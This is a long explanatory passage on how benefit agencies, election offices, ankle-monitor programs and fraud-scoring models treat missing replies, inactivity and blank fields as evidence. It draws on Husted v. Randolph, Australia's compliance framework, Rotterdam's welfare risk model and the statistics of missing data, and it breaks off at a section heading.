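On November 13, 2026, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, offered states a "hold harmless" period until June 30, 2027. A state that accepts must still assess whether people meet the work requirement, but it may not deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing it. CMS also urged states to use reliable data before asking people for information, to explain in each notice what the state had already verified, and to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information.

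States have until December 11 to choose whether to delay enforcing Medicaid work rules (Galewitz, 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). By November 20, four had said they planned to delay, including California and Connecticut (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Four days later, about a dozen planned to. Iowa had decided against a delay and was due to start on December 1 (ABC News, 2026, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*, a report by the Associated Press).

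SNAP, the food assistance program, gives states a reason for caution. The same 2025 law extended its work requirement to more people, and participation fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and ABC News reports that officials there blamed the state's own trouble implementing the new rules.

The delay also gives states an unusual chance to measure how many people who don't reply are in fact eligible. A state could send its notices as planned, record who did not reply, and then telephone or visit a random sample of those people to find out whether they were working or exempt. They would keep their coverage even if the state wrongly inferred that they were ineligible. Fewer people may reply when their coverage doesn't depend on it, so the study would probably overstate how many eligible people fail to reply under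 real enforcement. The follow-up would still show which links had failed, and the state could repair some of them before July.

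## Inactivity and lost signals

In a Medicaid renewal, the agency asks for information and waits for a reply. Other systems monitor activity that nobody has requested, such as a vote, a bank transaction or the regular signal from an ankle tag, and act when it stops. The person may not know that anyone was monitoring it.

### From a gap to a sanction

A system of this kind restarts a timer at each sign of activity and raises an alert if the timer reaches a set threshold. The agency then presumes a cause, such as a house move or an escape, and imposes a sanction, such as removal from a register or an arrest. Crossing the threshold turns the gap between two entries into an event with a date and a label, which later programs can count like any other event.

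A gap in activity is stronger evidence when the person is normally more active. If someone acts at random times, on average r times a year, the chance that they do nothing for t years is e^(−rt). Suppose a bank treats a savings account as abandoned after three years without a transaction. A customer who uses the account about once a year has a 5% chance of doing nothing for three years, while one who uses it about once every five years has a 55% chance.

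Because the timer runs continuously, it also has many chances to go wrong. If an ankle tag has a one-in-1,000 chance each hour of raising an alert because of a harmless fault, about half of wearers will have at least one such alert in a month.

When a timer runs out, either the person has done nothing or the channel has failed to record what they did. A regular test signal helps distinguish these cases. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts*, the base unit in a monitored person's home calls the server every six hours. If a call does not arrive, staff know that something is wrong with the unit or its connection, but not whether somebody unplugged it. An electoral roll has no such signal, so election officials have to ask whether a voter they have not heard from still lives at an address.

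### Ohio's inactive voters

The US Supreme Court's *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018) concerned Ohio's method for finding voters who had left the district where they registered. The state uses Postal Service change-of-address data, but according to a disputed figure, as many as 40% of people who move do not notify the Postal Service. Ohio has therefore also used a timer since 1994. Unlike SAVE, which flags a voter because of an entry in a database, the timer flags a voter because there are no recent entries.

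If an Ohio voter has no "voter activity" for two years, the local elections board sends a prepaid card asking whether they still live at the same address. Activity includes voting in any federal, state or local election, signing a petition or updating an address. A voter who replies that they have not moved stays on the roll. If a voter does not reply and remains inactive for four more years, including two federal general elections, the state presumes that they have moved and removes them.

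The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 lets a state remove someone for moving only if the person confirms the move in writing, or fails to return a confirmation card and then does not vote through the next two federal general elections. The act also bars states from removing anyone "by reason of the person's failure to vote". A 2002 federal law added that no state may remove a voter "solely" for that reason. Two advocacy groups and an Ohio resident sued, arguing that Ohio used non-voting twice, first to decide who was sent a card and then to complete the removal.

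### What an unreturned card shows

According to Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, Ohio sent cards to about 1.5 million people in 2012, nearly a fifth of its registered voters. About 60,000 replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not. The remaining 1.2 million or so did not return the card.

Of the people who replied, 20% had moved. Silence was therefore evidence of a move only if more than 20% of all recipients had moved. If exactly 20% had, movers and non-movers replied at the same rate, so silence had a likelihood ratio of one and was not evidence either way. If fewer had, movers were more likely than others to reply, so silence was weak evidence that a person had stayed.

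Nobody knows how many recipients had moved. Breyer used a rate of about 4% a year, the share of Americans who move to another county. The majority used more than 10%, which includes moves within a county, because one county can contain several voting districts. Over the two years before the card, these rates give about 8% and 20%. People who don't vote may well move more often than average, so the table also includes 40%.

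| Recipients who had moved | Movers who replied | Non-movers who replied | Likelihood ratio of silence | Silent people who had moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 17% | 0.60 | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 26% | 1.22 | 45% |

Even in the last row, an unreturned card raises the chance that someone has moved by only five percentage points, and most people who did not return the card still live where they registered.

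Ohio doesn't remove anyone at that point, and the four-year wait adds better evidence. If everyone had the same chance of moving each year, 22% of people would have moved at least once in six years at the lower rate, and 47% at the higher one. Some of the people who stayed will also vote during the wait, while those who left won't vote in the old district again. If half of those who stayed voted, the share of movers among the remaining non-voters could be as high as 36% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one. Ohio's presumption may be right more often than not, but almost all the evidence for it comes from the passage of time and from not voting, and very little comes from the card.

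### Why the court upheld the process

The US Supreme Court ruled for Ohio by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion read the ban on removing voters "by reason of" not voting as a ban on removing them for that reason alone. A broader ban would have contradicted the rest of the 1993 act, which makes non-voting one of the conditions for removal. The word "solely" in the 2002 law confirmed this reading. Ohio also required an unreturned card, so non-voting was not the only cause. On this reading, the ban still stops states from removing people simply for not voting, which was once common, or from treating non-voting as conclusive proof that someone has died.

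The challengers argued that so many people throw the cards away that the state learns "absolutely nothing" from an unreturned one. Alito called this a "dubious empirical conclusion" and dismissed Breyer's "cobbled-together statistics", but he offered no other response rates. In his view, Congress decided that an unreturned card meant something when it made the card a condition of removal, and the court could not second-guess that. He added that the card is unlike junk mail because it needs no stamp and warns people that they may lose their registration. That is a weak reason to expect replies, since about 40% of people with a New York summons missed a court date even though they could be arrested for it.

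The majority called the unreturned card evidence of a move but declined to assess how strong that evidence was. In practice, this makes Ohio's process a default rule, because the consequence follows whether or not failing to return the card makes a move more likely.

Breyer argued that the act uses the card to "confirm" a move, so a state needs some other reason to suspect one first. Change-of-address data would be enough, as would a "do not forward" letter that comes back undelivered. The card itself goes by forwardable mail, so it can reach people at their new address, and most recipients ignore it whether they have moved or not. He wrote that an unreturned card adds no more to a failure to vote, as evidence of a move, than the fact that the voter had gone on vacation.

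Breyer was right about the evidence, but the legal question is closer because Congress did make failure to return the card a condition of removal. The undelivered letter he described is still a better trigger than a voter's inactivity, because it is a direct sign that the person no longer lives at the address.

### Suspending jobseekers' payments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has much shorter timers. It applies to people on income support who must look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks in a job plan. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it, but external employment providers decide whether a person has missed a requirement without a valid reason.

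After a missed requirement, most people have five business days to give a reason or make contact again before the system suspends their payment. If they then don't complete the steps to reconnect within four weeks of being told, they can lose the payment altogether. Each failure without a valid reason also earns a demerit. After five demerits in six months, the benefits agency, Services Australia, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If it decides they are, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where any further failure suspends their payment immediately. The first penalty costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

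In 2023-24 providers issued 1,373,295 payment suspensions to 734,220 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Only 6,895 of those people, fewer than one in 100, received a financial penalty. The other suspensions were not necessarily mistakes, because someone who did miss an appointment can get the money back by reconnecting. But hundreds of thousands of people went without a payment for a time although nobody had found that they deserved a penalty.

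The Penalty Zone provides better evidence of error. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported there, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker. In 21% of the rejections, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, and in another 21% the person had misunderstood the requirement, for instance by turning up on the wrong day. Only 7% were in the category for cases with no failure, such as when the person had attended on time or the provider had not notified them properly. In most of the rejected cases, therefore, a failure had occurred, and the error was to presume that the person had no good excuse.

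The 27% figure may not apply to people outside the Penalty Zone, whose cases Services Australia does not investigate in this way. But DEWR also removed 17% to 19% of the failures it examined in desk reviews, including failures by people who had not yet reached the Penalty Zone.

A file that did not mention an illness or homelessness was poor evidence that the person had neither. Services Australia assessed 3,820 people between July and September 2024 and found that 51% could not meet their job plans, most often based on information they had only just disclosed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that some people might already have told a provider who did not record it, while others did not know what was relevant or found it hard to speak up.

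The Ombudsman called immediate suspension unfair, partly because someone who has just lost their income is in a poor position to argue their case. He recommended a review that would ideally give people in the Penalty Zone the same five days as everyone else. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department.

### Unlawful cancellations and a faulty timer

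Some of the cancellations were also unlawful. A 2022 law required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling their payment, as AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the software continued to cancel payments automatically until July 2024. By then 964 people had lost their payments. DEWR had received draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but let the cancellations continue for several months (finding quoted in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the service. By December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, averaging about A$1,440 each.

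A separate fault affected the four-week timer. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* dates it to December 2020, when the department introduced the five-day period before suspension. DEWR discovered the fault in September 2024 and stopped these cancellations. It has since changed the system to count from the correct dates and send the notices as intended. If the timer counts from the wrong date, or a notice is not sent, the system can record four weeks of silence from someone who did not know they had to respond.

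This fault could have affected far more people than the 964. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counted more than 80,000 cancellations under the four-week rule in a single year, and the Ombudsman cited a Guardian analysis that put the number of people with unlawful cancellations above 300,000. Some of them may not have lost money they were entitled to, since someone who has found a job has little reason to reconnect with an employment service. DEWR said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that compensation decisions would take into account whether the person had found work or was earning too much to qualify.

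Cancellations under the four-week rule resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing suitable work. The Antipoverty Centre and other groups objected that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. The reductions and cancellations for persistent failures remain on hold until the department has put safeguards in place, including human involvement in key decisions. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, expected them to resume in early 2027.

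A human decision-maker will not help much if the deadline is counted from the wrong date. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who claimed unemployment benefit in June 2025. Services Australia granted it on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a job plan within 28 days of an interview. At least 26 of those days had passed before he knew he would receive the benefit.

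### Ankle monitors that lose their signal

Courts and probation services in the United States use GPS ankle monitors to track people, often as an alternative to jail. In Los Angeles County, the device picks up satellite signals and sends its data over the mobile phone network to a central computer, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. A gap in the data can therefore come from a failure of the satellite signal, the phone network or the battery. An official told the Albuquerque Journal that a vehicle roof can block the signal and that a nearby mirror can make the wearer appear to be elsewhere. One defendant brought in a charging cord that a puppy had chewed.

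The thresholds can be short. For one type of device, Massachusetts lists an alert for ten minutes of movement without a satellite signal within an hour. Someone walking around a large building might set it off. In Oklahoma, a signal that interferes with the device's phone connection raises a "jamming" alarm "whether intentional or not", according to the State of Oklahoma's *GPS Alerts and Violations*. An officer who sees only the word "jamming" could easily assume the interference was deliberate.

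More than 80% of ankle-monitor alerts in Cook County, Illinois, were false, according to a University of Chicago analysis reported by Chapman and Frazier in *False alarms*. Alerts there led to phone calls and visits from sheriff's officers. There is no comparable national figure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that alerts in the federal system often resulted from poor phone service, weak GPS signals or faulty equipment. According to Rudolph and Nasseri, it also found that the office administering the federal courts had no robust program for analysing the causes of alerts.

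Thirteen monitored offenders in Wisconsin told reporters that the state's system had repeatedly failed and that officers had jailed them over false alerts. The corrections department called the system reliable but acknowledged that nobody had audited its performance (Wisconsin Watch). The offenders had a reason to blame the equipment, but without an audit the department could not show that they were wrong.

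False alerts also make it harder to catch real violations. An AP investigation found that alerts for lost satellite contact and dead batteries were overwhelming some agencies, which then missed alarms about people now accused of new crimes. In Los Angeles County, some people took off their monitors and officials did not notice for a long time. The county's probation chief blamed poor oversight of the contractor rather than GPS itself (LAist, *Los Angeles County Probation Department finds flaws in electronic monitoring*).

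A longer threshold reduces false alerts but gives anyone who escapes more time before an alert. Suppose 1,000 wearers each lose their signal harmlessly five times a day, for ten minutes on average, and gap lengths follow the same kind of formula as in the savings account example. A ten-minute threshold would produce about 1,840 false alerts a day, a thirty-minute threshold about 250, and a one-hour threshold about 12. But with the one-hour threshold, someone who deliberately blocked the signal would have an hour's head start.

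An agency can avoid some of this trade-off by checking other data before it sends an officer. A low-battery warning just before the gap suggests a flat battery, while an alert from the strap suggests the wearer tried to remove the device. If twenty monitors in the same neighbourhood stop transmitting in the same minute, the phone network has probably failed.

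## Prediction models that learn from missing data

A prediction model learns from past cases how to treat missing data, whereas Ohio decided in advance what six years without a vote would mean, and the makers of ankle monitors decided how long a signal had to be lost before it raised an alert. If applicants who left a field blank turned out to be fraudulent more often than others, the model gives a higher score to the next applicant who leaves it blank, even though nobody at the agency chose that rule. This can make the scores more accurate, but only while fields are left blank for the same reasons as before.

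### Three reasons a value can be missing

Statisticians classify missing values using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let X be all the true values in a person's file, including unrecorded ones, and let R mark which are missing. The scheme's categories differ in what R depends on.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the gaps are unrelated to anything in the file:

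P(R | X) = P(R)

An example is a scanner that jams now and then and loses the income page of whichever application is going through it.

Values are missing at random (MAR) if the gaps may depend on the recorded values, X_obs, but not on the unrecorded ones:

P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs)

Suppose an agency interviews older applicants by telephone, and the interviewers often forget to enter the rent. Older applicants will then have more missing rents, so the gaps are not random in the everyday sense. But among applicants of the same age, those with high rents are no more likely to have a blank than those with low rents.

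Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. P(R | X) then cannot be simplified in this way. For example, applicants with large savings might leave the savings box empty because the true figure would disqualify them.

An agency cannot tell from its own files whether its missing data are MAR or MNAR, because it would need the missing values to find out. However, *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agency can test whether people with a blank had different outcomes from people without one. If they did, the missingness is informative. Whether missingness is informative matters more for prediction than the mechanism behind it, and an agency that knows the outcomes of its past cases can measure this directly.

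### What a model does with a blank

Developers usually fill the gaps in a file before a model uses it, a step called imputation. The simplest method uses the average of the recorded values, and more elaborate ones estimate each missing value from the rest of the file. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants report savings averaging €2,000 and the other 20 entries are blank. If the scanner lost those 20 pages, €2,000 is a reasonable guess. If each of the 20 applicants is hiding €20,000, the true average for all 100 is €5,600, but filling the blanks with the recorded average gives €2,000. In both cases the imputed figures look like recorded ones, as Robodebt's averaged earnings did.

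A missingness indicator keeps the two apart. It is an extra input that equals 1 if the original value was missing and 0 if it was not. Van Ness and colleagues worked out what a linear model does with it. With a single input whose blanks hold the average, the model's prediction for anyone with a blank is

E[Y | R = 1]

which is the average outcome, Y, among past people with a blank. With several inputs that are independent of each other, each missing for reasons that depend only on its own value, the weight on the indicator for input j is

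E[Y | X_j missing] − E[Y | X_j observed]

If 20% of past applicants with a blank had committed fraud, compared with 3% of the others, the indicator would add 17 percentage points to the score. It would add the same amount whether the applicant was hiding savings or a page had jammed in the scanner.

Decision trees can handle missing values without imputation. A tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether their income is above €15,000, and a person with no recorded income fits neither branch. *Imputation for Prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) describes how XGBoost, a popular program that combines many trees, places such people. During training it tries sending them left, sending them right and giving them their own branch, and keeps the option that produces the smallest error. People with missing values therefore end up with the group they most resembled in the training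 data. A developer who never added a missingness indicator may not realise that the model is using missingness.

### Why blanks predict outcomes

Records often exist because someone who knew more than the file contains decided to create them. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a blood test, so the order reflects the worry, whatever the result.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether having an order on file was associated with survival three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 tests. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die than those without one. For the other 22, patients with an order were less likely to die, because doctors order tests such as cholesterol panels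 at routine check-ups, which healthy people attend.

The researchers also compared each result with the timing of the order, including the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind. The result, the timing or both improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing did better than the result in 118 of those. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count at 4 p.m. was abnormally low and 91.4% of those whose count at that hour was abnormally high.

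These models were deliberately simple, each built around one kind of test, and the records date from 2001 to 2006. The outcome also depended partly on missing data. The hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients to the Social Security Administration's death file, so a patient whose death was missing from the file or did not match counted as alive.

The same effect distorts any study that uses only well-documented people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that severely ill surgical patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A researcher who excludes patients with too little data therefore studies a sicker group than the hospital treats.

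Benefit files probably contain similar traces. If caseworkers ask for extra bank statements only when something seems wrong, a model will learn that having bank statements on file predicts fraud. This prediction will stop working once the agency starts asking everyone for them.

### From indicators to avoiding blanks

Data scientists had long added missingness indicators without much theory to support the practice. Van Ness and colleagues showed that in linear models, when values are missing completely at random and the gaps are unrelated to the outcome, the best weight on each indicator is zero, so with enough data the indicators do no harm. With many inputs and few records, however, a model can fit chance patterns in the blanks. The researchers therefore proposed testing each indicator against the outcome and keeping only those with a significant relationship. In their experiments, which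 included hospital records, this selective method did at least as well as using every indicator, and better when there were many inputs.

Le Morvan and Varoquaux then tested whether better imputation leads to better predictions. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random from 19 datasets, filled the gaps with four imputation methods, and trained three kinds of model on the results, with and without missingness indicators. Better imputation helped the weaker models, but it barely improved XGBoost, which was the most accurate. Adding indicators reduced the benefit further.

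More surprisingly, the indicators improved predictions even though the gaps were random and so unrelated to the outcome. A likely reason is that a flexible model can use them to distinguish real numbers from filled-in ones and rely less on the filled-in ones. All 19 tasks involved predicting a quantity from numerical inputs, so the effects may differ in size for a fraud model that predicts yes or no from both numbers and categories.

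Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, took a different approach and trained models to need missing values as rarely as possible. Their method minimises

prediction error + α × ρ

where ρ is the share of people for whom the model uses a value that is missing, and α sets how heavily the developer penalises this. In their example, an ordinary decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment begins with a brain scan, which 77% of the patients never had. The alternative tree begins with a short memory and reasoning test and uses the scan only for patients who score badly on it, all of whom had one. Its accuracy was 0.73 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree.

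A benefits agency could follow the same pattern by having its model use an employer's wage return only for applicants who say they have worked. The method helps linear models less, because they must either use an input for everyone or drop it for everyone. It also assumes that values go missing in the same way during training and use.

Some researchers now report separately how much missingness contributes to a model's predictions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists among its sources of bias the fact that clinicians order tests when they suspect a problem, and it measures how much the pattern of testing adds to the predictions. An agency could do the same for a fraud score by training the model twice, once with information about which fields are blank and once without it, and comparing the results.

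### When a new form changes the blanks

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the term "missingness shift" for the problem that arises when the pattern of missing values changes after training. The people and their outcomes stay the same, but the process that removes values from their files changes.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit each year and 5% of the applications are fraudulent. Of these applicants, 1,000 leave a field about previous addresses blank, and 200 of them are committing fraud. The model learns that a blank means a 20% chance of fraud. The agency then moves the field to the back of the page, where half of all honest applicants miss it. Fraudulent applicants leave it blank as often as before.

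| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old form, field blank | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Old form, field completed | 300 | 8,700 | 3.3% |
| New form, field blank | 200 | 4,750 | 4.0% |
| New form, field completed | 300 | 4,750 | 5.9% |

The model still gives a score of 20% to everyone who leaves the field blank. That is now 4,950 people, so the scores imply 990 cases of fraud when there are only 200. If the agency investigates all 4,950, 96% of the people it investigates will be honest. A blank is now slight evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio for fraud of 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). The new layout may confuse fraudulent applicants as well, but even if all 500 of them left the field blank, they would make up only 9.5% of the blanks.

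The agency can spot this without knowing who is honest, because the share of forms with a blank jumps from 10% to almost 50%. But to learn what a blank now means, it has to investigate a random sample of the new blanks, and it should stop using the field until it has done so.

Marking the gaps often helps, but it did not in this example. Zhou and colleagues proved that the best prediction for a given file stays the same after the shift if the gaps are marked and either arise independently of everything else or depend only on fully recorded information. The gaps in this example did neither, because fraudulent applicants originally left the field blank more often than honest ones for reasons that nothing else in the file captured.

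Even when the condition holds, a model trained on data with one mix of gaps can fail on data with another. In *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) show that this can happen when a model relies on accidental correlations, such as two fields that were usually blank together in the training data. They cite traffic records in which the share of missing readings fell from 37% in the first half of a year to 23% in the second, possibly because of newer sensors.

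A change in missingness can also mislead an agency about which data are worth collecting. Developers often compare data sources using only the files that have all of them. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, built an artificial case in which this comparison makes one of two equally useful inputs look worse than the other, with an AUC of 0.66 instead of 0.83. They recovered the correct value by giving more weight to complete files of the kinds that usually have gaps. The correction works only if the recorded information explains which files are complete.

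### When a gap looks like a zero

The shift is harder to correct when the database stores missing values as zeros. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for Covid-19 as vaccinated. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report to the hospitals. If the tested adults were typical of the region, between 59% and 84% of those without a vaccination mark had received a dose. If the provider had added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the records would have changed suddenly without any change in the patients' health.

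If files don't mark missing entries, a developer cannot work out how many there are. Suppose 40% of an agency's old files show income from a partner, but only 20% of its new ones do, although the applicants have not changed. The files would look the same whether 40% of applicants have such income and the old form recorded all of them while the new one misses half, or 80% have it and the old form missed half while the new one misses three-quarters.

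Zhou and colleagues found that the developer does not need to know which is true. In both cases the new form records a partner's income for half as many people as the old one, and the developer can adjust the model using this ratio alone. In effect, the developer can delete half of the partner incomes from the old files at random, so that they resemble the new ones, and train the model again. Without an adjustment, a linear model can do worse than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

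The correction assumes that each field loses values by chance, at a constant rate. This assumption would also fail if honest applicants found the form more confusing than fraudulent applicants did, and the agency might not notice because missing values are not marked as blanks it could count.

### Groups with more blanks than others

Blanks are usually more common in some groups than in others. Suppose again that there are 10,000 applicants, now divided into two groups with the same 5% rate of fraud. In the larger group, of 8,000 people, 5% of honest applicants have a blank in some field. In the smaller group, of 2,000, 30% of honest applicants do, perhaps because many of them work for employers who file on paper. In both groups, 40% of fraudulent applicants have a blank.

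| | Fraudulent with a blank | Honest with a blank | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 160 | 380 | 30% |
| Smaller group | 40 | 570 | 7% |
| Both | 200 | 950 | 17% |

A model that does not distinguish the groups gives every applicant with a blank a 17% chance of fraud, which is too low for the larger group and much too high for the smaller one. If the agency investigates everyone with a blank, an honest person in the smaller group is six times as likely to be investigated as one in the larger group. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the applicants but more than half of the people investigated, although its members are no more dishonest.

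Imputation can do similar damage. If the smaller group has lower wages, replacing its missing wage values with the overall average makes its members look better off than they are, so they could miss out on a benefit.

Telling the model which group each person belongs to would correct the scores, but if the groups differ by ethnic origin, that may be unlawful, and even if lawful it would mean treating people differently because of their origin. Dropping the field avoids the problem but makes the model somewhat less accurate, though Stempfle and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is often small. Obtaining the missing wage records from the employers would be best, since that removes the blanks instead of reinterpreting them.

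### Applicants who choose what to leave out

If applicants know how the model treats a blank, some will leave out whatever would count against them. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with US college admissions, where applicants may submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. A college cannot distinguish an applicant who took only the ACT from one who took both and is hiding a poor SAT score.

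In their example, each score is either high or low. Judging by past students, the college would like to accept applicants who report only a high ACT score and reject those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. It cannot do both, because the second group would withhold their SAT scores. The rule with the fewest errors rejects everyone who submits only a high ACT score, including those who never took the SAT.

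The researchers call a classifier truthful if withholding information never helps. Formally, let x be a complete application and x′ the same application with some values left out. A classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

for every such pair. They developed three ways to train one. The first finds the rule with the fewest errors but needs to know how common each kind of application is, and with limited data it can overfit. Another trains several classifiers, each requiring a particular set of values, and gives applicants the best result from any they have the values for. The third is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes or no, in which reporting a value can only raise an applicant's score. In tests on real data, the collection of classifiers was the most reliable with few inputs, and the regression did best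 with many.

These methods protect an agency from manipulation by being strict with people who have gaps in their files. Under a truthful rule, someone with a blank can be treated no better than the worst-treated person who could have produced the same file by leaving something out. That is reasonable if most applicants could supply the information, but harsh on those who never had it. An agency can avoid this trade-off by finding out whether the value exists, for example by asking the testing company. Krishnaswamy and colleagues also assume that applicants know the rule, which was not true of the people Rotterdam scored.

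### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code through freedom of information requests, and the city accidentally released the training data inside another file. The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, which causes problems because nobody knew the outcome for everyone else.

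Some of the inputs came from free-text fields in which caseworkers recorded their impressions. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports republished by the Pulitzer Center, the system converted any comment to 1 and a blank to 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The city had in effect built a missingness indicator and discarded the content of the comments. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

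Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers were less likely to have written comments in fields such as "attitude" for recipients with weak Dutch. When the journalists ran an invented migrant worker through the model, those blanks raised the worker's score slightly. This is a real case of unequal missingness, though its effect was much smaller than the direct effect of language skills. When the journalists scored two copies of the data that differed only in language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group.

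Another input stored each person's language as one of 265 codes. About half of people had the code 0, and they were over-represented among those with high scores. The code may have meant that nobody had recorded a language, but when the journalists asked, the city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city did not know. A model can find a pattern in such a code even when nobody can say what the pattern represents.

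The model also used inactivity. *rotterdam risk scores*, an online tool that runs the original model, prints the tests that a person's data pass through. Some trees separate people with no missed meetings from people with at least one, and others do the same for incoming phone calls in the past year. Other tests use the number of days since someone last updated the notes on a person's qualities, which reflects the caseworker's activity as much as the recipient's. A count of zero calls could mean that the person never rang or that nobody logged the call.

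The effect of each input depended on the branch a person had already reached, so the same zero for contact could raise one recipient's score and lower another's. There was therefore no general answer to whether a recipient should ring the city more often.

Rotterdam defended the model's purpose, saying the city wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly because the longer an error continues, the more unpleasant the result for the resident. That is a fair reason to check files, but the model was a poor way to choose them. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random, and the label it was trained to predict combined honest mistakes with deliberate fraud.

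The city accepted the findings of bias and said its own tests had produced similar results. It also conceded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the model's inputs four times before withdrawing it. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to 2021, while the Municipality of Rotterdam's *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, states that the city has not used the model since the beginning of 2022. The city said it was designing a replacement but would not share the details.

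### France's family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also scored its claimants for risk. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Without an audit, the agency had no measure of whether blanks or a lack of contact raised some families' scores more than others'.

The journalists' method in Rotterdam would be a good way to find out. An auditor could take the families with the highest scores, replace each blank or zero that might be a gap with a range of plausible values, and score them again. If many families dropped out of the high-risk group, the model had selected them because of missing information. The auditor could then compare groups, such as single parents and couples, to see which were selected because of gaps most often.

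## Missing outcomes and the measurement of error

An audit of France's model could show which families it selected because of gaps in their files. To judge how often the model was right, the auditor would also have to know which families the agency had overpaid. Agencies often don't know this, so they count people they never investigated as honest, people who never replied as ineligible, and decisions that nobody appealed as correct. These assumptions all tend to make a system look more accurate than the evidence justifies.

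### Bounds for a hit rate

Suppose an agency flags 100 people and asks each for evidence. It establishes that 30 are ineligible and 40 are eligible. The other 30 never reply, so the agency stops their payments and counts them as ineligible too. It then reports that 60% of its flags were correct (its hit rate), although it has evidence against only 30 people.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing outcomes without guessing them. It separates what the agency knows from what it doesn't:

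P(ineligible) = P(ineligible | outcome known) × P(outcome known) + P(ineligible | silent) × P(silent)

The first product is 30/70 × 0.7, or 0.3. In the second, P(silent) is also 0.3, but the share of silent people who are ineligible could be anything from zero to one. The hit rate is therefore 30% if none of them are ineligible and 60% if all are. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds, and the agency can honestly report only that range.

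The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who stayed silent, so more cases do not reduce it. An agency that flagged 100,000 people and got the same proportions would still have a range of 30 percentage points.

Leaving out the people who did not reply gives a hit rate of 43% (30 out of 70), but this assumes that they are ineligible exactly as often as those who did. Assuming only that they are ineligible at least as often gives a range of 43% to 60%. That assumption is reasonable if most of the letters arrived, but it may be wrong if most of the people who did not reply had moved house.

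### Silent families in the Child Benefit figures

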